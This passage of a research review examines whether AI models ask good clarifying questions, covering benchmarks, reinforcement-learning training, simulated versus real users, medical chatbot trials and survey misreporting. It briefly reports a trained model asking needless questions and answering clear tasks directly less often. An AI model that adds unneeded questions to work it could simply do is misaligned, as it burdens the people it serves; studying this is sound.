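The researchers test each problem once for every possible answer, so a model that always guessed "dolphin" would be right in only one of the four versions. They also record whether the facts a model obtained leave only one possible answer, which they call final sufficiency. This matters because a model can guess correctly without having enough facts. Suppose a model collects enough facts in 40 of 100 cases and stops with two equally likely answers left in the other 60. It would guess correctly in about 30 of those 60, so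 it would be right in about 70 cases overall.

### Noticing a gap but underestimating it

Huang and colleagues mainly tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generations and several smaller open models, all older than today's best. These models judged only 0.6 percent of the incomplete logic problems to be complete, but they were much worse at estimating how many facts were missing. When two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

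The models also had trouble identifying the missing facts. When the researchers asked for the smallest set of facts that would determine the answer, no model was right more than 40 percent of the time with two missing facts, or more than 20 percent with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. The models solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied the missing values, so reasoning was not the obstacle.

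Models that underestimate a gap tend to stop too early. When one fact was missing, models that asked good questions in the first three turns tended to obtain enough information (a correlation of 0.60). With three missing facts, that correlation disappeared and success depended more on persistence. The correlation between success and the number of turns rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three. These correlations are rough because they compare a small number of models. A poor first question did little harm if the model kept going. For 12 of 14 models, success rates differed by at most 5 percentage points between conversations that began with a question about a needed fact and those in which only the second question asked for one.

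Huang and colleagues built the medical problems from diagnostic flowcharts, in which the order of questions matters. With pelvic pain, for example, the right examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that followed the flowchart's order gave more accurate answers, even among conversations in which the model eventually obtained every necessary fact.

A model can ask good questions and still get the wrong answer because it makes poor use of the replies. In 20 questions, some models asked questions with similar expected information gain but differed considerably in how often they identified the object. When the researchers gave the same finished conversations to several models, some identified the object much more reliably than others.

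### Asking about facts that would change the decision

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ask2Decide in November 2026. The benchmark measures whether models can distinguish missing facts that affect a decision from those that are merely interesting. It consists of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and blending ingredients for sweets. The model receives a request and a set of incomplete or outdated records. An operator, played by a person or a simulated user, knows the facts that the records lack. The records might list a vehicle as available until 11:40, although it has to be back by 10:00. The model can question the operator and use optimisation software before it submits a plan.

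Each plan receives a loss between 0 and 1. The best possible plan scores 0, a plan that nobody could carry out scores 1, and other plans score the fraction by which they fall short of the best. Tang and colleagues then calculate how much each hidden fact matters:

value of a fact = the lowest, over all plans, of [the larger of: the plan's loss if the fact is false, and its loss if the fact is true]

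Asking has no value if the same plan is best in both cases. In the sweets task, the best blend earns $2,800 at today's prices. With an outdated price for glucose syrup, the expected profit would be $3,250, and with an outdated price for maltose it would be $5,110. Both prices affect the profit, but only the maltose price changes which blend is best. A model that knows the other facts therefore gains nothing by asking about glucose syrup. Question B in the earlier hospital example had no value at the 20 percent threshold for the same reason.

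The benchmark also includes "twins", facts that resemble the important ones but make no difference to the best plan. The twin of the vehicle's 10:00 deadline is a 10:40 deadline for another vehicle. A model that asks about everything will learn equal shares of both kinds of fact, while one that bases its questions on its plan should learn more of the important ones. The table shows results with a simulated operator that Tang and colleagues modelled on real people. The last two columns cover what the operator disclosed before the model's first plan.

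| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when given every fact | Important facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

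When the models received every fact at the start, only 5 to 28 percent of their plans were impossible to carry out. Most of the loss therefore came from missing information. The models were not very good at finding the information that mattered. Except for GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything, they learned important facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins. The margin of error on each share is around 10 points, so this small preference is uncertain.

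On the 17 larger tasks for which the researchers could calculate exact values, GPT-6.1 Sol showed no preference for the important facts over the twins. It asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37 percent of the important facts and 39 percent of the twins.

The models would probably do better in an ordinary conversation, because the operator here answers only questions about a specific object, such as "when does vehicle 1 have to be back?" A model that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing. Tang and colleagues adopted this rule so that a model couldn't obtain every fact with one question, but a real dispatcher might well mention the deadline in response to a general question. General questions may be even more useful for personal inputs. A researcher who asked Lola's family whether anybody else helped to look after her could have learned about the neighbour without thinking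 to ask about neighbours.

### False premises

People sometimes give wrong information, and a model that only asks for more will build on the mistake. AskBench tests how models handle both missing and false information. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, took questions from existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. They removed important facts from 400 questions and inserted confident false claims into another 400. Each question has a checklist of the facts to obtain or the claims to correct.

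In one example, the user says that metformin, a diabetes drug, works by making the pancreas release insulin, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. The model should point out that metformin mainly reduces how much glucose the liver makes.

In 75 percent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every false claim before answering, but it obtained every missing fact in only 12 percent. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 60 and 12 percent. Gemini still answered 57 percent of the questions with missing facts correctly, so here too accuracy overstates how well the model asks. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

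The difference between the two tests is not surprising, because a model can use general knowledge to correct the claim about metformin, but not to detect that a patient has falsely said they never smoked. AskBench's false premises are mistakes about science, mathematics and the reasoning in a problem, so a good score is not evidence that a model can detect misreporting.

### Noticing a gap and wording the question

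LexPilot separates two skills that most benchmarks combine. Zhang and colleagues used 432 Chinese civil judgments to create conversations between the person suing and a legal adviser. Each conversation has two versions, one with the facts that decided the case and one without them.

In the first test, the model must recognise which conversations are incomplete. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.72 averaged over complete and incomplete conversations. In the second test, the researchers tell the model to ask for clarification and give it two attempts. It passes if at least one of its questions is relevant to the dispute and answerable from the facts on file. Claude Opus 5 also did best on this test, but failed in 26 percent of cases.

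Models that were good at one of these skills were not always good at the other. LegalOne-8B, a small model built for Chinese law, recognised incomplete conversations better than all five open general-purpose models in the test. But it wrote a useful question in only 62 percent of cases, a lower rate than most of the general-purpose models.

In the final test, the model predicts whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the person's claims. The scores in the table measure agreement with the court, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than confusing either with "partly supported".

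| Information available | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete conversation, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Up to three rounds of the model's own questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Questions that obtained the decisive facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Questions that missed the decisive facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| Complete conversation | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

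Asking questions improved the predictions of eight of the ten models in the full test. The average gain was 0.041, only about a quarter of the difference between predicting from incomplete and from complete conversations.

All three models in the table predicted less accurately after an exchange in which irrelevant questions missed the decisive facts than with no exchange. The researchers prepared these exchanges in advance to contain either the right facts or the wrong ones, and other differences between the conversations may have contributed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an extra question will at worst waste someone's time.

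### Training a model to ask

Zhao and colleagues also tried to train the skill in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using reinforcement learning. The model gained points for asking about items on the checklist and for a correct final answer. It lost points for irrelevant questions and lost the most for answering too soon. They trained one version on questions with missing facts and another on questions with false claims.

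| Test and model | Correct answers | Every checklist item resolved | Asked an unnecessary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts, before training | 33% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Missing facts, trained on missing facts | 62% | 68% | 3% |
| False claims, before training | 44% | 19% | 0.8% |
| False claims, trained on false claims | 55% | 89% | 46% |

Training made the model ask questions and make corrections more often. It also improved results on an adapted version of QuestBench's mathematics problems, where the model trained on missing facts increased its accuracy from 32 to 54 percent.

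Training also led to more needless questions. After training on false claims, the model asked at least one unnecessary question in nearly half of the conversations that contained such claims. In another test, the original model answered every clearly worded task directly, while the version trained on missing facts did so for only 62.5 percent of them. All the results for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, so the test may have included as few as eight such tasks.

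The training evidently made the model better at answering medical exam questions in general, so some of the improvement in accuracy probably has nothing to do with asking. On ordinary exam questions with no information missing, the version trained on missing facts also rose from 65 to 94 percent, and the version trained on false claims reached 99 percent. The shares of checklist items resolved are more direct evidence about asking, but the language model that judged them had also awarded the points during training. Another judge also found the trained model better than the original, which makes it less likely that training had merely taught it to score well with the first judge.

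The training method mattered too. When Zhao and colleagues had the same model imitate example conversations instead, it resolved all the missing facts in 58 percent of cases, but its score on a broad set of health conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.25. These experiments show that a small and now fairly old model can learn to ask more, but not how much similar training would help the strongest current models, which start from a higher level.

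### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users are cheap and can repeat the same test thousands of times, but most of the results above depend on how they reply, and real people may reply differently. Tang and colleagues measured the difference by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of their planning tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drew up the plans. The participants had notes on the hidden facts and could see whether each plan would work. The researchers compared the participants' 321 replies with those of a default simulated user, a language model with the same notes and simple instructions.

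The simulated user wrote longer replies than the human participants but disclosed fewer facts per reply, an average of 1.24 compared with 1.36. The two differed most after the model had submitted a wrong plan. People often replied only that the plan was wrong, or gave a hint. They omitted the fact needed to correct the plan in 43 percent of these replies, while the simulated user omitted it in 7 percent.

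Suppose a plan has a vehicle returning at 11:30. A person might reply "no, that won't work", and the model then has to find out why. The default simulated user would almost always add that the vehicle must be back by 10:00, so the model could correct the plan without asking any questions. Its final score would then partly measure how helpful the simulated user was.

With the default simulated user, 48.5 percent of first plans and 6.1 percent of final plans were impossible to carry out. With people, the figures were 32.9 and 7.6 percent. The simulated user therefore made the model look worse at the start and better at recovering, since the share of impossible plans fell by 42 percentage points with the simulated user and by 25 with people. The 1.5-point difference between the final plans is too small to mean much by itself.

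Tang and colleagues use only the first plan to judge how well a model asks questions, because a rejection reveals so much information. Final plans can hide large differences between models. GLM-5.3 Flash asked less than one question per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. The other three models started with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 and all finished between 0.42 and 0.45.

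The researchers also built a more realistic simulated user, which was used for the Ask2Decide results in the earlier table. It copies how often the participants gave short answers, hinted or withheld a correction. After a wrong plan, it omitted the necessary fact in 48 percent of replies. Across 11 measures of how people reply, it differed from the human participants about half as much, on average, as the default version did.

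In a comparison on 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 20 optimal final plans with the realistic simulated user and 17 with the default one, but its average loss was slightly higher with the realistic one because more of its plans were impossible to carry out. With both users, the model's first plans were far worse than when it received all the facts at the start. The main finding of Ask2Decide therefore seems fairly reliable, but small differences in final scores are not.

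Other benchmarks provide weaker evidence that their simulated users behave like real people. Zhao and colleagues replaced their simulated user with two other language models and got similar replies, but this shows only that simulated users resemble one another. Legal experts checked that LexPilot's simulated user answered accurately and did not disclose too much, but this does not show that it replied as a layperson would. Tang and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons in which simulated users were more cooperative than real ones and made models look more successful.

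A test's rules can distort scores even more than the simulated user does. In a strict version of AskBench, the model's first message had to contain only clarifying questions or corrections. On cases with false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84 percent to 1 percent, mainly because it answered immediately in 387 of 400. It still corrected all the false claims in 74 percent of cases, and had not become worse at recognising them.

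### Predictions about the user and tasks set by the user

Of these benchmarks, only LexPilot is clearly about predicting something that will happen to the person answering. The user wants to know how a court will decide their case, and the missing facts are mostly about their own affairs. But the simulated user's facts come from the court's judgment, written after a judge heard both sides. A real person seeking advice before a trial would know less, and might believe things the court later rejects.

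Real people may also leave out facts they know. Zhang and colleagues had 16 students read summaries of real cases for two minutes and then write to a legal adviser from memory, as if they were the person suing. Law students included 86.6 percent of the decisive facts and other students 68.1 percent, in messages of similar length. The other students apparently found it harder to tell which facts mattered. However, all the students were describing a stranger's dispute, and people may remember their own disputes better or describe them less fairly.

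The medical problems in MediQ, AskBench and MT-InfoSeek are about patients, but not about the user in the same sense. The facts come from exam questions, textbooks and clinical guidelines, and include test results that a patient might not know. One AskBench example requires details of a heart tracing. A model that asks for them may be reasoning well about a diagnosis, but it is not asking for a personal input.

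In Ask2Decide, the user sets a task and the hidden facts concern vehicles, staff and prices. The remaining problems in MT-InfoSeek are mostly puzzles. In the main tests of all these benchmarks, whoever answers the model's questions wants it to succeed and has no reason to lie. The participants in Ask2Decide had even less reason than most people to withhold information, because they were reading out notes about someone else's vehicles.

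## Experiments on whether questions help the people who answer them

In most benchmarks, whoever answers the model's questions already has the missing facts written down. A real patient has to realise that a fact matters, and later decide what to do with the model's reply. Several research groups have run experiments with members of the public, almost all about health.

### When people decide what to tell the model

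Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two medical scenarios each, from a set of ten. Each scenario described the participant's supposed symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including some irrelevant details. Participants had to choose a level of care on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

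The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, and the fourth used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
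|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the whole scenario. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people who used their usual sources as for people who used the models. All four groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care and were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 56.3 percent for the models alone.

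The table shows that with GPT-4o, success fell by 29 percentage points when the model had to rely on what a participant told it, and by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Better questions could reduce the first drop but would do less to reduce the second. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Participants were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones, since 38.7 percent of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

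Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted, but the other nine never did. One participant held back facts to test the model's suggestions against them.

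The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, they focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Elsewhere in the study, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A model correctly told one of them to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

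All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants were also only playing patients, so they had no true answer if a model asked about something the scenario omitted. But the scenario gave them the relevant facts in plain words, which may have made their task easier than a real patient's. Simulated users would not have revealed the problem, because they named relevant conditions much more often than the participants did (60.7 percent of the time) and had trouble with different scenarios.

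The experiment also didn't compare a model that interviews people with one that doesn't. Participants led the conversations, so the results show what can happen when people have to guess what a model needs to know.

### Random assignment to being questioned

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) made that comparison with people who described their own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app each talked to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The first version behaved like an ordinary chatbot and left users to volunteer information. The second went through a fixed set of questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The third covered the same topics but could skip any that seemed irrelevant. The fourth and fifth made up their own questions, and the fourth also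 showed its current list of possible diagnoses after every answer.

Participants could report a diagnosis from a clinician right after the conversation or two weeks later. The chatbot counted as correct if its top five suggestions included that diagnosis.

Each of the four questioning versions was more accurate than the ordinary chatbot. The two based on doctors' questions were right in 77.5 percent of cases and the two that generated their own in 72.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In tests on stored records, too, a fixed list can do about as well as questions chosen for each person. Breda and colleagues report that questioning improved accuracy by an average of 27.57 percent. The ordinary chatbot was right in about 59 percent of cases if this is a relative increase, or about 47 percent if it means percentage points.

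This is the most direct evidence that asking people questions improves a prediction about them, but the measure of accuracy is weak. Only 1,228 participants reported a usable diagnosis, and they may have misremembered it or misunderstood their doctor. Some already knew their diagnosis before the interview, and a longer interview gives them more chances to mention details they learned from a doctor. Part of the improvement may therefore come from facts that an undiagnosed patient couldn't have supplied.

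The accuracy figures also exclude people who did not complete a conversation, roughly two-thirds of the about 40,000 who enrolled. If the longer interviews led more people with vague or minor complaints to quit, the versions that asked questions would have been left with easier cases.

Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (*Symptom checkers*, 2026) argue that neither written scenarios nor patients recruited at clinics can show how accurate symptom checkers are at home. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them document their symptoms and the care they receive. Breda and colleagues came closer to this than Bean and colleagues because the participants in Breda's study were at home with real complaints. However, Breda and colleagues could check the chatbot's answers only for participants who saw a clinician and reported it.

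A more accurate list of diagnoses is useful only if people act on it sensibly. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients who used a symptom-assessment platform became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. The platform gave advice as well as asking questions, so the advice may have caused these improvements.

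### What people think of being asked

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined whether people might still prefer a chatbot that simply answers. They did this while developing a "Wayfinding AI", a version of Gemini that tries to find out about a person's situation instead of relying on what they first typed. They began with interviews in which people tried prototypes on their own health questions.

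In the first round, one prototype answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other had to ask at least four questions before it answered. Eight of ten people preferred the one that asked first. One of them said it meant they didn't have to work out how much information to give, which was the difficulty Bean and colleagues' participants had faced.

The second round went less well. The prototype now put its questions in the same message as its answer, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. The answers were long, with the questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Some people didn't notice them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". Even a good question can therefore go unanswered because of where it appears in the message.

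In the final version of the Wayfinding AI, the researchers put the questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a column beside it. People no longer had to wait for an answer, because the system gave a provisional one and refined it as they replied, much as Early and colleagues had proposed for predictions of energy use.

The researchers then had 130 people use both this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, to explore a health question of their own. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 88 percent of its first replies, compared with 8 percent for the ordinary model. People rated their satisfaction with each system separately on six measures. They were significantly more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI's helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it understood their goals, how well it tailored its replies, and how efficiently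 it gave them useful information, but not with its ease of use.

Participants were less favourable to the Wayfinding AI when they compared the systems directly. They still preferred it for helpfulness, relevance, tailoring and understanding of goals. But they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or help in achieving their goal, nor on which system they would choose for a future question.

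All these outcomes are people's own ratings. The researchers also measured the length of the conversations, but nobody checked whether the answers were medically correct. The two systems differed in both layout and how much they asked, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the extra column.

People seemed to find questions most worthwhile when they wanted to know what was causing a symptom. In these cases, conversations with the Wayfinding AI averaged 4.96 turns, compared with 3.29 for the ordinary model. On other topics, conversations with the Wayfinding AI weren't longer. In the interviews, some people who preferred the ordinary model felt their question didn't need narrowing down.

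### Taking histories from patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. During the chat, AMIE updates a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, which it uses to choose its next question. Before giving its assessment, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct any mistakes. The patient's doctor then receives the transcript and a summary.

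Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to see a doctor. Eight weeks later, researchers used the patients' medical records to establish the final diagnosis. It was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90 percent of cases and was the first suggestion in 56 percent. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the questions contributed or whether answering them left patients better off.

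Other doctors, who did not know which diagnoses were AMIE's, judged its lists to be about as good as those of the patients' own doctors. However, the patients' doctors had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent. The evaluators rated the doctors' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

For two patients, the chat's questions revealed that the recorded reason for their appointment was not what they wanted to discuss, an error that affected the whole consultation. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. The study excluded both topics, so these patients had to leave it.

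A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Brodeur and colleagues report three occasions on which the supervising doctor clarified or corrected something. In one, AMIE had told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to up to six chats. The study has since been published in The Lancet (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

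A much larger trial in China did have a comparison group. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 people at two hospitals to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, to use it with help from staff, or to see a specialist without it. Most were patients, and the rest were relatives or other carers. PreA asked about the patient's symptoms and history and wrote a report, which the specialist read just before the consultation.

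Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for people who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Specialists found PreA's reports much more useful than the control reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex.

The trial doesn't show whether the answers led to better diagnoses. Tao and colleagues compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes, not with diagnoses confirmed later. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7 percent of cases. In most of the other cases the specialist had written nothing to compare, and outright disagreement was rare. A specialist who had just read PreA's suggestion might also have been more likely to agree with it.

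### Feeling heard and having an influence

People who had used PreA rated their specialists as more attentive (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.36) and found it easier to communicate with them (3.99 compared with 3.44), even though their consultations were more than a minute shorter. Tao and colleagues also compared the histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments in the specialists' notes, and found no detectable difference between patients who had used PreA and those who had not. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than guessing.

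Patients therefore felt more listened to, though there was no clear sign that their answers had changed the specialists' decisions. They may have given higher ratings partly because they knew they were trying something new. The answers may also have influenced decisions in ways that the incomplete notes didn't capture. But the result fits an older finding about human decision-makers. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work towards a target that an experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some could give it only after the target was final, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand considered the procedure the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still considered it fairer than those who had no say did.

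If people react to models in the same way, a lender could make its decisions seem fairer by asking questions whose answers its model doesn't use. Satisfaction ratings are therefore poor evidence that people influence a prediction. Developers could measure influence more directly by rerunning the model without the person's answers and counting how often the decision changes. A count near zero would show that the answers had almost no influence, but a high count would not prove that they made the decisions more accurate.

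We can learn little from the medical trials about the other two parts of agency, which are being able to decline a question and knowing what an answer will do. None of the trials compared people who could refuse a question without consequences with people who could not. The versions of SymptomAI and the Wayfinding AI that updated their answers during the conversation let people see the effect of each reply, but only after they had given it. Everyone in these trials also wanted good medical advice, whereas someone who has been refused a loan might care much less about having had a say.

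### The burden of answering

Answering questions takes time, and the time saved may be someone else's. In the Chinese trial, people who used PreA alone spent an average of 3.51 minutes with the chatbot and 3.14 minutes with the specialist, or 6.65 minutes in total. Those who did not use it spent 4.41 minutes with the specialist. PreA therefore saved the specialist about 1.3 minutes per patient, minus about 11 seconds of extra reading, but took 2.2 more minutes of the patient's time. The extra time may matter little if patients can answer in the waiting room, since the average wait was more than half an hour. It would matter more if they had to answer during working hours or before every appointment.

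Few people abandoned these interviews. In Boston, 100 of the 114 patients who began a chat with AMIE completed it. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the other 14 cases to technical failures, departures from the study's procedures and the two exclusions, so boredom doesn't seem to have been a major problem. However, the conditions favoured completion, because the patients received at least $25 and a doctor watched their screen. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, between 25 and 30 people dropped out of each group that used a model, compared with 20 in the group that used its usual sources. That difference could be due to chance.

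Records from public services could show how people behave when they aren't paid or supervised, but only if the records include unfinished sessions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (2026) compares 116,890 sessions on a free symptom checker, where users could choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation. It covers only completed sessions, so it can't show which format more people abandoned.

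The people who find questions hardest to answer are the least likely to take part in a trial. The Boston practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed to join. People over 60 made more than half of the visits, but only 39 percent of the participants said they were 50 or older. Patients needed English as their main language, an account on the practice's website and a device other than a phone. More than half of the participants said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms. Among the people who compared the Wayfinding AI with ordinary Gemini, 61 percent had at least a bachelor's degree.

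The participants in the PreA trial were more varied. About 15 percent had no more than primary schooling, and 37 percent had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan. Consultations became shorter at every level of education and income, and people who used the chatbot alone did as well as those who had help from staff. The designers had worked with patients and health workers to simplify the language, allow spoken answers and keep the interview to about ten turns. This suggests that careful design can remove much of the burden, at least for people who can use a mobile phone, as all participants had to.

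Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, asked patients and community health workers what they found difficult about medical chatbots. Respondents mentioned starting a conversation, controlling its length, steering it towards what they wanted to discuss and correcting the chatbot's mistakes. The researchers made video lessons of up to 30 seconds on such problems and tested them on 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone used the same chatbot, and a randomly chosen half received the lessons.

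Evaluators then scored the conversations for how well people understood their own health needs, without knowing who had received the lessons. People who had received them averaged 2.95, compared with 2.34 for the others, and had longer conversations. The benefit was twice as large for people aged 40 or over as for younger people (0.76 points compared with 0.38), but smaller in rural areas than in towns (0.53 compared with 0.73). Because everybody used the chatbot, the trial measured the effect of teaching people how to answer but not of the questions themselves.

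Some obstacles were practical. In an early test in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, poor network connections kept six of ten people from completing a consultation, so the researchers added offline functions and reduced the amount of data the chatbot used. In another early test, 12 of 20 people preferred speaking to typing, which was common among older people and those who had trouble reading.

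Evidence about harm to such groups is scarce. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), included only four studies, all from high-income countries and about systems that follow fixed rules. In one of them, researchers recruited 4,456 users of a Dutch app that advises people whether to see a doctor, but could assess the safety of the app's advice for only 126.

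## Experiments on sensitive questions and false answers

The people in the health trials wanted good advice, so they had little reason to mislead a chatbot. But people also misreport when the only risk is that someone will think less of them. Survey researchers can measure this by comparing answers with official records or medical tests. American surveys have long overstated voter turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points because some nonvoters say they voted. A review of earlier studies found that 30 to 70 percent of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) cites both figures.

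### What people misreport

People generally overstate what others admire and understate what others might hold against them. According to *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, they tend to exaggerate how well informed, cultured and public-spirited they are, and to underreport illegal behaviour, their finances and some illnesses, including cancer and mental illness. Hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies are likely to ask about these underreported subjects.

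Blair and colleagues tried to measure how large such errors usually are by collecting 30 years of list experiments. In a list experiment, one group sees several harmless statements and says how many are true of them, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the groups' average counts shows roughly how common the sensitive trait is without anyone having to admit to it. Estimates from direct questions usually differed from the list estimates by less than 10 percentage points, and for prejudice there was almost no difference.

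Those small differences are consistent with the high rates of denial among drug users. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients use a certain drug and half of those users deny it. A survey would put drug use at 5 percent, only five percentage points too low, but a model that makes predictions about individuals would get a false answer from half of the users.

The model could partly allow for this if its developers trained it on similar answers. Of the 95 patients who say no, 5 use the drug, so the model would learn to predict a 5.3 percent chance of drug use when a patient says no. But suppose the training answers came from a confidential survey, and a hospital then uses the model in a setting where 8 of the 10 drug users deny it. Of the 98 patients who then say no, 8 use the drug, or 8.2 percent, but the model would still predict 5.3 percent. *Sensitive questions in surveys* concludes that misreporting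 is common and "largely situational", so the rate of misreporting can easily change in this way.

Some people give false answers for reasons other than embarrassment. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach et al., 2020) discusses people who misreport to make a survey less of a burden. Systems that choose each question based on earlier answers may be particularly vulnerable to this, because people can learn that answering "no" avoids follow-up questions.

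### Telling a computer instead of a person

People often admit to more when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer asks the questions. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study in which researchers asked university graduates about poor marks and compared the answers with the university's records. Graduates falsely denied poor marks most often to a human interviewer on the telephone. They did so less often to an automated telephone system or on a website, but false denials were still common.

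Most studies have no such records, so researchers assume that if more people report a sensitive behaviour, more of them are telling the truth. *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* reviews 20 studies of sexual behaviour in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, most of which compared face-to-face interviews with a computer that plays recorded questions. People were more likely to tell the computer that they had several partners, had paid or been paid for sex, or had experienced forced sex. For condom use and some other topics, some studies found more reporting on the computer and others found less.

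Medical tests provided much weaker evidence that people answer a computer more accurately. The review found five comparisons in which researchers had checked answers against biological markers, such as signs of infection. The methods did not differ significantly in three. Of the other two, one found a worse match for answers given to the computer and one found a better match. Some of the additional reports to the computer may therefore have been mistakes, or the markers may have been too crude to detect more honest answers.

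Other studies have failed to find the expected benefit, or found it only for some people. *Does Computer Survey Technology Improve Reports on Alcohol and Illicit Drug Use* compared French surveys and found that the usual pattern seemed to hold for young men but not across all ages and both sexes. In *Examining differences in cigarette smoking prevalence among young adults*, online surveys were expected to produce the highest smoking rates, but they produced the lowest for men, women and non-Hispanic white people. The surveys reached different people, which may explain the result.

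Even where the survey method matters, it may change few answers. A British study, *Using the Web to Collect Data on Sensitive Behaviours*, compared people's answers to a web survey with their answers to an earlier interview, part of which they had completed themselves on a computer. The method made a significant difference to about a third of the questions, usually with people reporting more sensitive behaviour on the web. But more than 90 percent of individual answers stayed the same.

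The evidence on mental health is more consistent. *Mode Effects Between Telephone and Web Interviews* summarises studies in which people reported fewer depressive symptoms when an interviewer took part than when they answered online. A hospital asking about low mood may therefore have good reason to let patients type their answers.

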